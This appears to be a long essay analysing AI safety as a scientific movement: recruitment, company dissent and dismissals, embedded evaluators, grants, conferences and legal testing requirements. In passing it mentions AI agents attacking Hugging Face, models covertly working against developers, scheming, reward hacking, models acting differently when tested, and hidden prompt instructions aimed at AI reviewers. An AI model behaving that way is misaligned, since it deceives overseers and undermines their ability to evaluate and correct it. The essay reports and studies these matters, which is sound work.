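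The study by Ahmed and colleagues is descriptive and deliberately leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, most of which also train newcomers in their own assumptions. It also appeared in a special issue that, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes, criticised the influence of a few wealthy industrialists over what computer scientists can say. But the study's account of mutual reinforcement matches what the programmes report about themselves.

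Some of their selection clearly favours people who are already close to the field. In the empirical track at MATS, research skill makes up half of an applicant's score, and the assessors multiply that half by 1 if the person's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Someone with perfect marks but distant experience therefore scores

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8$$

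and loses a fifth of the total. This rewards experience rather than belief, and any laboratory would do something similar. Personal acquaintance is harder to defend. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that choosing somebody he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet.

Motive matters as well. Kairos screens strongly for applicants who "actually care about making AI go well", according to a comment under its 2026 announcement by a student organiser who knows its programmes but doesn't work there. Outsiders can see this as a test of faith. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion of the community to what you feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor who is sympathetic to the cause, has warned on LessWrong that some claims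 there lead established researchers to think its members are very confident and know very little.

Those researchers don't necessarily reject the danger. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which used interviews and a 2022 survey, researchers who thought the arguments about AI risk were invalid had been cited less, on average, than those who didn't. People at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic to the arguments. The forums may put off some academics who would accept much the same argument from a colleague. That would fit Gates and Burns's finding that researchers liked technical writing by fellow researchers. Many of the experts in Field's survey had had little contact with the ideas, and student groups and courses for beginners are unlikely to reach them.

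Why should it matter if recruits think alike? The social scientist Scott Page has a theorem that makes one cost precise. Let $\theta$ be the true value of something, $s_i$ the estimate of person $i$, and $c$ the average estimate in a group of $n$ people. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

The group's error equals the average individual error minus the spread of opinion. If an advance in AI is ten years away, two forecasters who say 6 and 14 years are each wrong by four, but their average is exactly right. If both say 14, their average is also wrong by four. A programme that picks recruits who share its expectations may therefore weaken the field's forecasts, even if every recruit is competent. The theorem applies only to averaging estimates, though, and a research team also needs enough common ground to work together.

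Programme organisers say they want more variety. MATS tells applicants that people "from a wide range of backgrounds can meaningfully contribute", and in 2026 it replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central one, which should reduce the influence of personal acquaintance in the early stages. The Seeding Initiative's list of priority universities includes Howard, Spelman and Brigham Young, which are far from the Bay Area socially as well as geographically. The published figures don't yet show who gets in as a result of these efforts. The new applicants drawn by this year's incidents may do more to change the mix, since they needn't have read LessWrong first.

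Selecting for motive also makes sense because the skills a safety researcher learns are useful for making AI more powerful. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three former fellows said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on training models at Anthropic. A commenter asked Kairos how it would avoid helping companies move faster. The student organiser replied that safety is so neglected that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, and that Kairos did much better than that.

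The commenter wasn't satisfied, and a hypothetical example shows why. If 900 people are making AI more capable and 100 are making it safer, a programme that adds 50 to each group improves the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But it also gives the companies 50 more people to speed up their work. Whether this helps overall depends on whether the danger comes mainly from too little safety research or from AI advancing too fast for anyone to keep up.

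## AI safety work inside companies, nonprofits and government institutes

People who finish fellowships such as MATS usually go to AI companies, nonprofits or government institutes, which don't offer tenure. Frickel and Gross's account of who can risk dissent relies on secure academic posts, so it may not cover them. The theory does apply outside universities to some extent. Geneticists ran much of the campaign against mutagens from Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, and green chemistry began in the EPA. But neither institution sold the chemicals its scientists worried about, whereas many AI safety researchers are paid by the companies that build the systems they consider dangerous.

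### How many people, and who employs them

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others, and made "an intuitive guess" at the size of each based on its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications.

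His estimate for 2022 had been 400 people in all, which implies annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{1100}{400}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 40\%$$

Some of that growth isn't real, because McAleese's later list includes organisations he had left out before. His own model gives 21 per cent a year for technical staff, but this is probably too low because the model assumes every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which makes the field look bigger in the past than it was.

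McAleese's current count may also miss many people. A reader noticed that he had revised past figures only upward, and suggested that the true current number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count. McAleese attributed the revisions to the longer list and the new model. The list still leaves out many Chinese groups, and it can easily miss academics who work on safety in departments whose names don't mention it.

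If the field kept growing at the rates McAleese found, it had about 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff in 2026. These numbers are probably too low, since Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly tripled that year. BlueDot's founder gives a more recent figure of two to three thousand, but it covers everyone who works full time on making AI go well, which may be a broader group.

The split between employers is much less certain, because McAleese grouped organisations by what they study. The evidence for each type is patchy:

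- **AI companies** probably employ a few hundred safety staff at most. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) relays an analysis by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who concluded that everyone in the industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm would fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI alone had about 4,500 employees at the time. McAleese put Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30, and a reader thought it was more than 40.
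- **Government institutes** are fewer but can be large. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, though McAleese might not count all of them.
- **Nonprofits** probably employ the most people, since they do much of the policy and advocacy work as well as research.
- **Universities** are the hardest to count, for the reason above.

### Dissent without tenure

A safety researcher who loses a job at an AI company for speaking out may soon find another, because rival companies want such researchers. But the researcher loses access to the unreleased models and internal data that made the criticism worth hearing.

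OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example of AI safety work inside a company. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it would do it. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later.

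Leike could speak freely partly because a competitor wanted to hire him. The job market protected him as tenure protects academics in the mechanism behind proposition 1. Other staff had less protection. The press revealed that month that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

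In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Evidently they didn't think the endorsement of such eminent scientists would protect them at work.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The next dispute at OpenAI concerned contact with outsiders. By 1 October 2026 the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to a CBS News article published that day, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that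 they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

Eight days later, the Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

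Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

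Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. A researcher can break a reasonable confidentiality rule with good motives, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. At a company, sharing findings with outside scientists can be part of the job and also grounds for dismissal. In a university department it is ordinary work, so this dispute could hardly have arisen there.

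### Who approves the papers?

Companies can also stop criticism before it appears, because their researchers usually need permission to publish. In December 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru objected and lost the job, in what Gebru called a firing and Google called a resignation. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that reviewers had told some researchers to strike a more positive tone. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

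Companies have some good reasons for such reviews. A paper can reveal a trade secret or help someone misuse a model, which safety researchers also worry about. But readers can't see which results a company has withheld. Suppose a company's staff test many safety methods and half of them fail. If the company publishes every success but only half of the failures, two-thirds of its published results will be successes. The literature would then make the methods look better than they are, even if every paper were accurate.

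### Evaluators with company laptops

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators check more of their work from within the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by 22 September, OpenAI's principles gave the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

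The private negotiations were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Trade secrets are difficult to separate from safety information because a new training method, for example, may be both valuable to rivals and the reason a model is dangerous.

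Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a report but can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

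A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms from the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
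| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
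| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

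These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as voluntary, but thought it clearly broke Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

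METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report from inside Anthropic, shows what a right to publish allows in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely. But it wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this assessment, a much broader scope than the categories Anthropic had described in October, and that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. There may be a good safety reason for this as well as a commercial one, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point they would most like to check.

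*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be trusted as a check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared building that also houses some of them. An accountant who had lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

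This criticism is a strong argument against relying on METR in place of a regulator, but a weaker one against giving METR access at all. According to NPR, even the redacted report alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. The evaluators therefore had some effect without formal authority.

### Government institutes

A government institute can pay researchers who don't want to depend on a company or a philanthropist. Britain turned its £100 million task force into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, so both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Government institutes have their own pressures, because a new minister can change an institute's purpose.

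The British institute also lacks the power to require tests, a power that helped make genetic toxicology permanent. It needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The American centre had problems too. In April 2026, when it was reportedly about to get a new director, Chris Fall, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* called government evaluations broken.

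Researchers move easily among these employers. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the British institute's chief scientist, and now leads the nonprofit Resolution. METR advises the European Union's AI Office and is a partner of the British institute, while companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Members of the movement can therefore keep working on AI safety when they change employers, which helps the movement cope with the lack of tenure. This mobility also means that researchers who criticise an organisation may be criticising a future employer.

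### Extending the theory

Sociologists have tried to extend Frickel and Gross's theory beyond academics who rebel inside their own discipline. Mikaila Mariel Lemonik Arthur studied "new knowledge movements", such as those that created women's studies and ethnic studies in American universities. In these cases, people with little academic status, many of them students, demanded change with the support of a larger movement outside the university. This describes the beginnings of AI safety better than proposition 1 does. Effective altruism and the rationalist community supplied the outside support, and student groups still bring the ideas to campuses. But Arthur's activists wanted universities to teach new subjects, while the AI safety movement mainly wants companies to build AI differently, or not to build some of it at all, which a sympathetic university department can't grant.

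Tom Waidzunas used the term "intellectual opportunity structure" for the rules and habits of a scientific field that can help or hinder outsiders. He studied the American "ex-gay" movement, which claimed that people could change their sexual orientation. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force rejected the claim that therapy was likely to do this, but it distinguished a person's orientation from the identity he or she adopts, which left some room for the movement's members. Outsiders can thus affect the terms a science uses even when they lose the main argument.

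Machine learning seems unusually open to outsiders. Researchers post papers online without waiting for peer review, and companies hire people without doctorates if they can produce results. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree would have been a bigger obstacle in medicine. This openness gives AI safety an opportunity that a count of jobs and grants would miss, although it didn't help much before researchers had language models to experiment on.

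Frickel told Muehlhauser that he was working on a "companion theory" about experts who take part in social movements. Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015), in *The Organization of Expert Activism*, call this participation "shadow mobilization". Experts often help a movement without being visible members of it, which makes them hard to find and study. In *Embodied, embedded or both?*, Frickel, Porcelli and colleagues later studied scientists and professionals active in environmental and community development movements around Boston to see how far experts' training and employment predict which movements they join.

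Applied to AI safety, the idea draws attention to people who wouldn't be counted as members of safety teams, such as an engineer in an ordinary product team who pushes for another test before release. It also draws attention to work across company boundaries, like Balesni's, in which employees of competitors pursue a shared aim. But the Boston experts joined movements made up largely of non-experts, whereas experts and aspiring experts fill most of AI safety's jobs. Much of the movement also operates openly. A company's alignment team has a name, a web page and vacancies, and the company benefits from the publicity.

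### Four descriptions of one movement

Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community. In political science, that usually means a network of specialists whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. The term fits people who advise governments or write the International AI Safety Report. It doesn't fit the field in 2005, when hardly anyone recognised its founders as specialists. It also suggests more agreement about policy than there is, since some members want to pause AI development while others are helping to build AI.

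AI safety could also be described as an elite philanthropic movement, since so few donors supply the grants. This description fits the nonprofits much better than the companies, which pay for their own safety teams. Those teams could instead be described as a corporate function, because alignment research makes chatbots more useful and a company can reorganise the researchers like any other department, as OpenAI did with the Superalignment team.

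Some safety staff at AI companies have put the cause before their employer when the two conflicted. Leike did, and by their own account so did the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody reports on the people who disagreed and kept quiet. Still, they show that some employees have commitments their employer didn't give them and can't easily take away. That is a good reason to call AI safety a movement rather than only a corporate function, though its members often depend on the organisations they want to change. Propositions 2 and 3 of Frickel and Gross's theory still apply, since companies provide resources and places to recruit, but its account of who can safely dissent needs the most revision.

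AI safety can also look like a public campaign, with open letters that tens of thousands of people sign. So far, only part of AI safety fits this description, and members disagree about whether that part should grow.

### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead its American organisation, argued that year that people in AI safety had relied too much on private influence. Many members of the public were already worried, and researchers who need good relations with AI companies can't press them very hard. An outside campaign can push harder and make the insiders' requests look moderate.

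MIRI has moved in the same direction, reversing its 2013 turn to research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

People who prefer to work inside institutions worry that a mass campaign needs simple demands, which may be the wrong ones. They also worry that if the subject becomes attached to one political party, the other may oppose even modest rules, and that members can't easily control what strangers do in the movement's name. The dispute depends partly on how much time people think is left. Slow persuasion inside companies makes little sense to someone who expects an uncontrollable system within two years.

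A mass movement would look much less like the scientific movements that Frickel and Gross describe. Its leaders wouldn't need standing in machine learning, which could weaken the claim to expertise that gets researchers into meetings with ministers. But ministers may pay more attention to experts when voters are worried too.

Research on other movements gives Elmore's argument some support. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as militant groups became more prominent in the 1960s. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group with the same cause, by making the moderate group seem less radical in comparison. Neither study covered moderates who worked for the organisation under attack, as many AI safety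 researchers do.

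## AI safety's entry into universities, journals and technical standards

In Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement ends when it either becomes established, with secure posts, training programmes and outlets for its work, or disappears. The theory sets no deadline for either outcome. According to the reader's notes in *R5*, Frickel and Gross also left open what lies between total success and total failure, which is where AI safety was in 2026.

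A movement has settled if its work would continue after the campaigners and their donors left. Seven indicators can show how close AI safety is to that point:

- Faculty posts: departments pay for them and fill them again when someone leaves.
- Doctoral programmes: students can train in the subject without a donor's fellowship.
- Conferences and societies: meetings recur without the founders' help.
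- Peer-reviewed journals: editors outside the movement publish the work.
- Public grants: agencies renew them after the first round.
- Textbooks: teachers outside the movement assign them.
- Required tests or standards: a law or regulator demands a particular test.

### Posts, centres and courses

Universities no longer lack students interested in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who was about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. David Krueger, who has long worried about extinction from AI, has a post at the University of Montreal. But departments mostly hire professors of machine learning, some of whom then work on safety. This makes safety posts hard to count, and a department can replace a safety researcher with someone who studies, for example, computer vision.

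A research centre can close if its university stops supporting it, even if it is well known and has willing donors. This happened to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford shut in April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, the philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley is still open after ten years.

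Britain has publicly funded doctoral centres in related subjects. King's College London and Imperial College have trained students in "safe and trusted" AI since 2019, and York opened a centre for the safety of autonomous systems in 2024. Their work is closer to safety engineering than to Bostrom's concerns. The field also has a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), but its author, Dan Hendrycks, runs a nonprofit that is part of the movement.

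Universities struggle to compete with companies for equipment and people. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that the average computer science doctoral stipend was about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. This belief may be partly mistaken, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do, but it still affects where people apply.

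### Public grants

Two public programmes have paid for university research on AI safety since 2023, and the US government announced a third in 2026.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a funding programme for AI safety research in February 2023. Its solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), names Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, alongside the agency. NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events, and ways of monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. It announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov says went to 11 projects.

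Britain's Alignment Project began in 2025 with a promise of £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That February 2026 announcement also promised a second round. UK AISI has since said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

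The newest programme is AI Forge, which NSF runs with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a funder of high-risk research for the American military. It covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) gives the planned size of the grants.

| Programme | Money | Length or number of projects | Latest known position |
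|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | $10.9 million announced | 11 projects | Archived; last deadline in January 2024 |
| Alignment Project, UK | More than £27 million | More than 60 projects in eight countries | Closed to applications |
| AI Forge, US | $750,000 to $3 million per project (planned) | Up to one year each | Asked universities to describe their capabilities by June 2026 |

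None of these programmes yet provides routine funding that could sustain a professor's laboratory. The movement's largest donor helped fund the first, and governments, companies and philanthropists funded the second.

In June 2026 AI Forge was still only gathering information from universities, but it is probably the best sign of the three, because the government has a reason to fund it that doesn't depend on the movement. Armed forces need systems that work as intended under attack. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) presents the research as a way to make "American AI dominance" secure and reliable, and doesn't justify it by the risk of extinction. But one of the programme's aims, preparing for human control over more capable future systems, is close to the founders' original concern, and its call to universities also appeared on LessWrong, as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. A funder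 with its own purpose could gradually change what "AI safety" means, a danger French green chemists also faced with their own label.

### Conferences and papers

AI safety still had no conference of its own in 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. By January 2026, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had a special track on AI alignment (AAAI, 2026). In 2009, a panel of the same association had recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The alignment track fills one of the 48 issues of the proceedings, and the main track received nearly 29,000 submissions, so alignment is now a recognised but small topic.

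The field also has a society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell leads. More than 800 people from 65 countries attended its second conference in Paris, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*. IASEAI lists 58 items in the proceedings. One proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, another tests advanced models for stealth, and a third predicts foot complications in diabetic patients. The society has brought safety and ethics researchers into one organisation, but it covers a much broader subject than the one Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom started.

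The fullest count of papers comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which also appeared in those proceedings. At the twelve conferences they studied, the number of papers on safety or ethics rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. That is annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{1871}{510}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 38\%$$

The 2025 figure of 1,275 leaves out two of the largest conferences. About 54 per cent of all the papers matched at least one safety keyword. Some of the increase only reflects the growth of AI research, since AAAI reviewed nearly twice as many papers for 2026 as for 2025.

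Repeat authorship is a better guide to whether a subfield is forming, because a settled subfield needs people who stay. Of the 20,690 people who wrote these papers, only 4,564 (22 per cent) wrote more than one. Many of the rest were probably students who had just started, though, and one-time authors are common everywhere, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for an established subfield such as computer vision.

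AI safety has no long-established journal of its own. This matters less than it would in chemistry, because machine learning researchers mostly present their work at conferences.

### Why so much of the work appears on forums

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts, where a good deal of AI safety research appears. Preprints are normal throughout machine learning, but posting research primarily on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is much more specific to AI safety.

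Researchers who avoid conferences and journals give speed as their main reason. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The IASEAI proceedings came out about five months after the conference. People who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to write papers at all. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described their thinking as "We can't be standing around writing."

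In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave for not submitting to machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason makes sense for a small team trying to solve a problem quickly, but it's a poor one for a movement that wants to change machine learning, because it has to persuade people who aren't already working with it.

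Peer review has serious faults. It is difficult, unpaid work, and some overworked academics now have ChatGPT do it. The International Conference on Machine Learning has condemned this and has forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would make an AI reviewer favour them. A forum post can get quicker and more detailed criticism than a conference paper, from readers who have thought about the subject.

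Forum criticism is limited because it comes mostly from people who share the author's assumptions. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s research on teaching language to apes. The ape researchers had badly wanted their animals to talk and read too much into a few striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues thought that safety researchers who already expected rogue AI might make the same mistake, especially because a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers. They took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

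People inside the field have similar worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. The most common answers included insularity, relying too much on theoretical argument, and putting people off with strange or extreme views. The experts didn't agree on any one mistake, and nobody from MIRI, the most criticised group, took part.

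Skipping peer review also makes AI safety research less trusted. Transformer points out that most Americans have confidence in scientists, and that slow procedures such as peer review and credentials help to earn it. A politician who can't judge a claim about deceptive AI will probably ask whether independent experts have checked it, and a good response on the Alignment Forum is not a persuasive answer. Company papers don't solve this problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from reviewers outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour.

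*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct as one remedy, building partly on Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the community depends heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The argument is that a close-knit community does less harm if outsiders can check and challenge its members' claims.

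This is sensible, but nobody has the power to enforce such a code. Mandatory sharing would also conflict with companies' confidentiality rules, and sometimes with safety, for example when the materials explain how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. A conference can reject a paper that breaks its rules, so the new tracks and proceedings are probably a more practical sign of change.

### Which tests does the law require?

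The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring tests for the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. These evaluations must use standardised, up-to-date methods, but the Act doesn't name any. A code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail. Developers who sign it must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and in many cases must bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers who refuse must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

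California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they choose the tests. The United States has no federal requirement of this kind.

China has something closer to a routine test with a pass mark. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements for chatbots and similar services. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Officials can therefore compare a result with a fixed number, much as they could with the Ames test. But the questions are mostly about forbidden political content, discrimination and other harmful text, so a model could pass the test and still be hard to control.

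Genetic toxicologists had the Ames test before Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, whereas Europe required AI evaluations before anyone had agreed on which to use. AI evaluations are also harder to standardise. A capable model might recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a chemical can't do. Amodei and colleagues warned of this problem with trip wires in 2016. Unlike a chemical, a model may also be updated every few months, which can make the old results useless.

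### A subfield, a profession or ordinary practice

AI safety could become established in universities as a subfield of computer science, with its own professors, students and conferences. Student demand, the alignment track and the new society are evidence for this outcome. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross also thought that movements institutionalize more easily in fields where people work collectively, and machine learning is such a field. The evidence against this outcome is the lack of renewable public money, the closure at Oxford and the companies' appeal to researchers. An academic subfield would suit researchers who need independence more than access to unreleased models.

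AI safety could instead become a profession of testers, as genetic toxicology largely did. The European rules create demand for outside evaluators, and Britain's institute and several nonprofits already assess advanced models. This profession lacks an agreed test, a recognised qualification and, in most countries, the legal right to examine a model if its developer objects. It would also risk becoming narrow, as genetic toxicology did when it settled on a few standard tests.

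In the remaining outcome, machine learning absorbs the work and the label fades because everyone does the work. Training models on human judgements, an idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has already become an ordinary part of making a chatbot. The many authors with a single safety paper would also fit this outcome if they are machine learning researchers who take up a safety question when it bears on their work. Some members of the movement want this outcome. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, spreading a safety mindset through AI research was one of the most common answers to the question of how the movement might prevent a disaster.

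A decline in papers using the term "AI safety" could mean either that machine learning had absorbed the work or that people had stopped doing it. Researchers could distinguish the two with the method that Nelson and colleagues used on green chemistry. Each year, experts would read a random sample of machine learning papers, without looking at the keywords, and record how many tested for problems such as reward hacking. If that share rose while use of the term fell, machine learning would have absorbed the work, but if both fell, the movement would be disappearing.

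The three outcomes can also occur together, each covering part of the work. Companies will probably absorb whatever improves their products, and testers will do whatever the law requires. Research on controlling systems much more capable than today's may not yet have customers or regulators asking for it, so universities or donors would have to support it. This research is closest to the founders' complaint. Without that support, AI safety could become a secure field but drop its original problem, as nanotechnology dropped Eric Drexler's.

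### Is there enough time?

AI safety's entry into these institutions may be too slow to matter. A student who starts an American doctorate in 2026 might finish in 2032 and wait several more years for tenure. By then AI systems may be doing most of the research. Four of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. They were speaking in 2023 and early 2024, when this was much more speculative. According to Anthropic's figures, by August 2026 AI was already doing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only light supervision.

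If Krueger is right, hardly any institution founded from now on will help, and events will overtake the movement before it can settle or fade away. Frickel and Gross didn't consider this reason for a movement to end.

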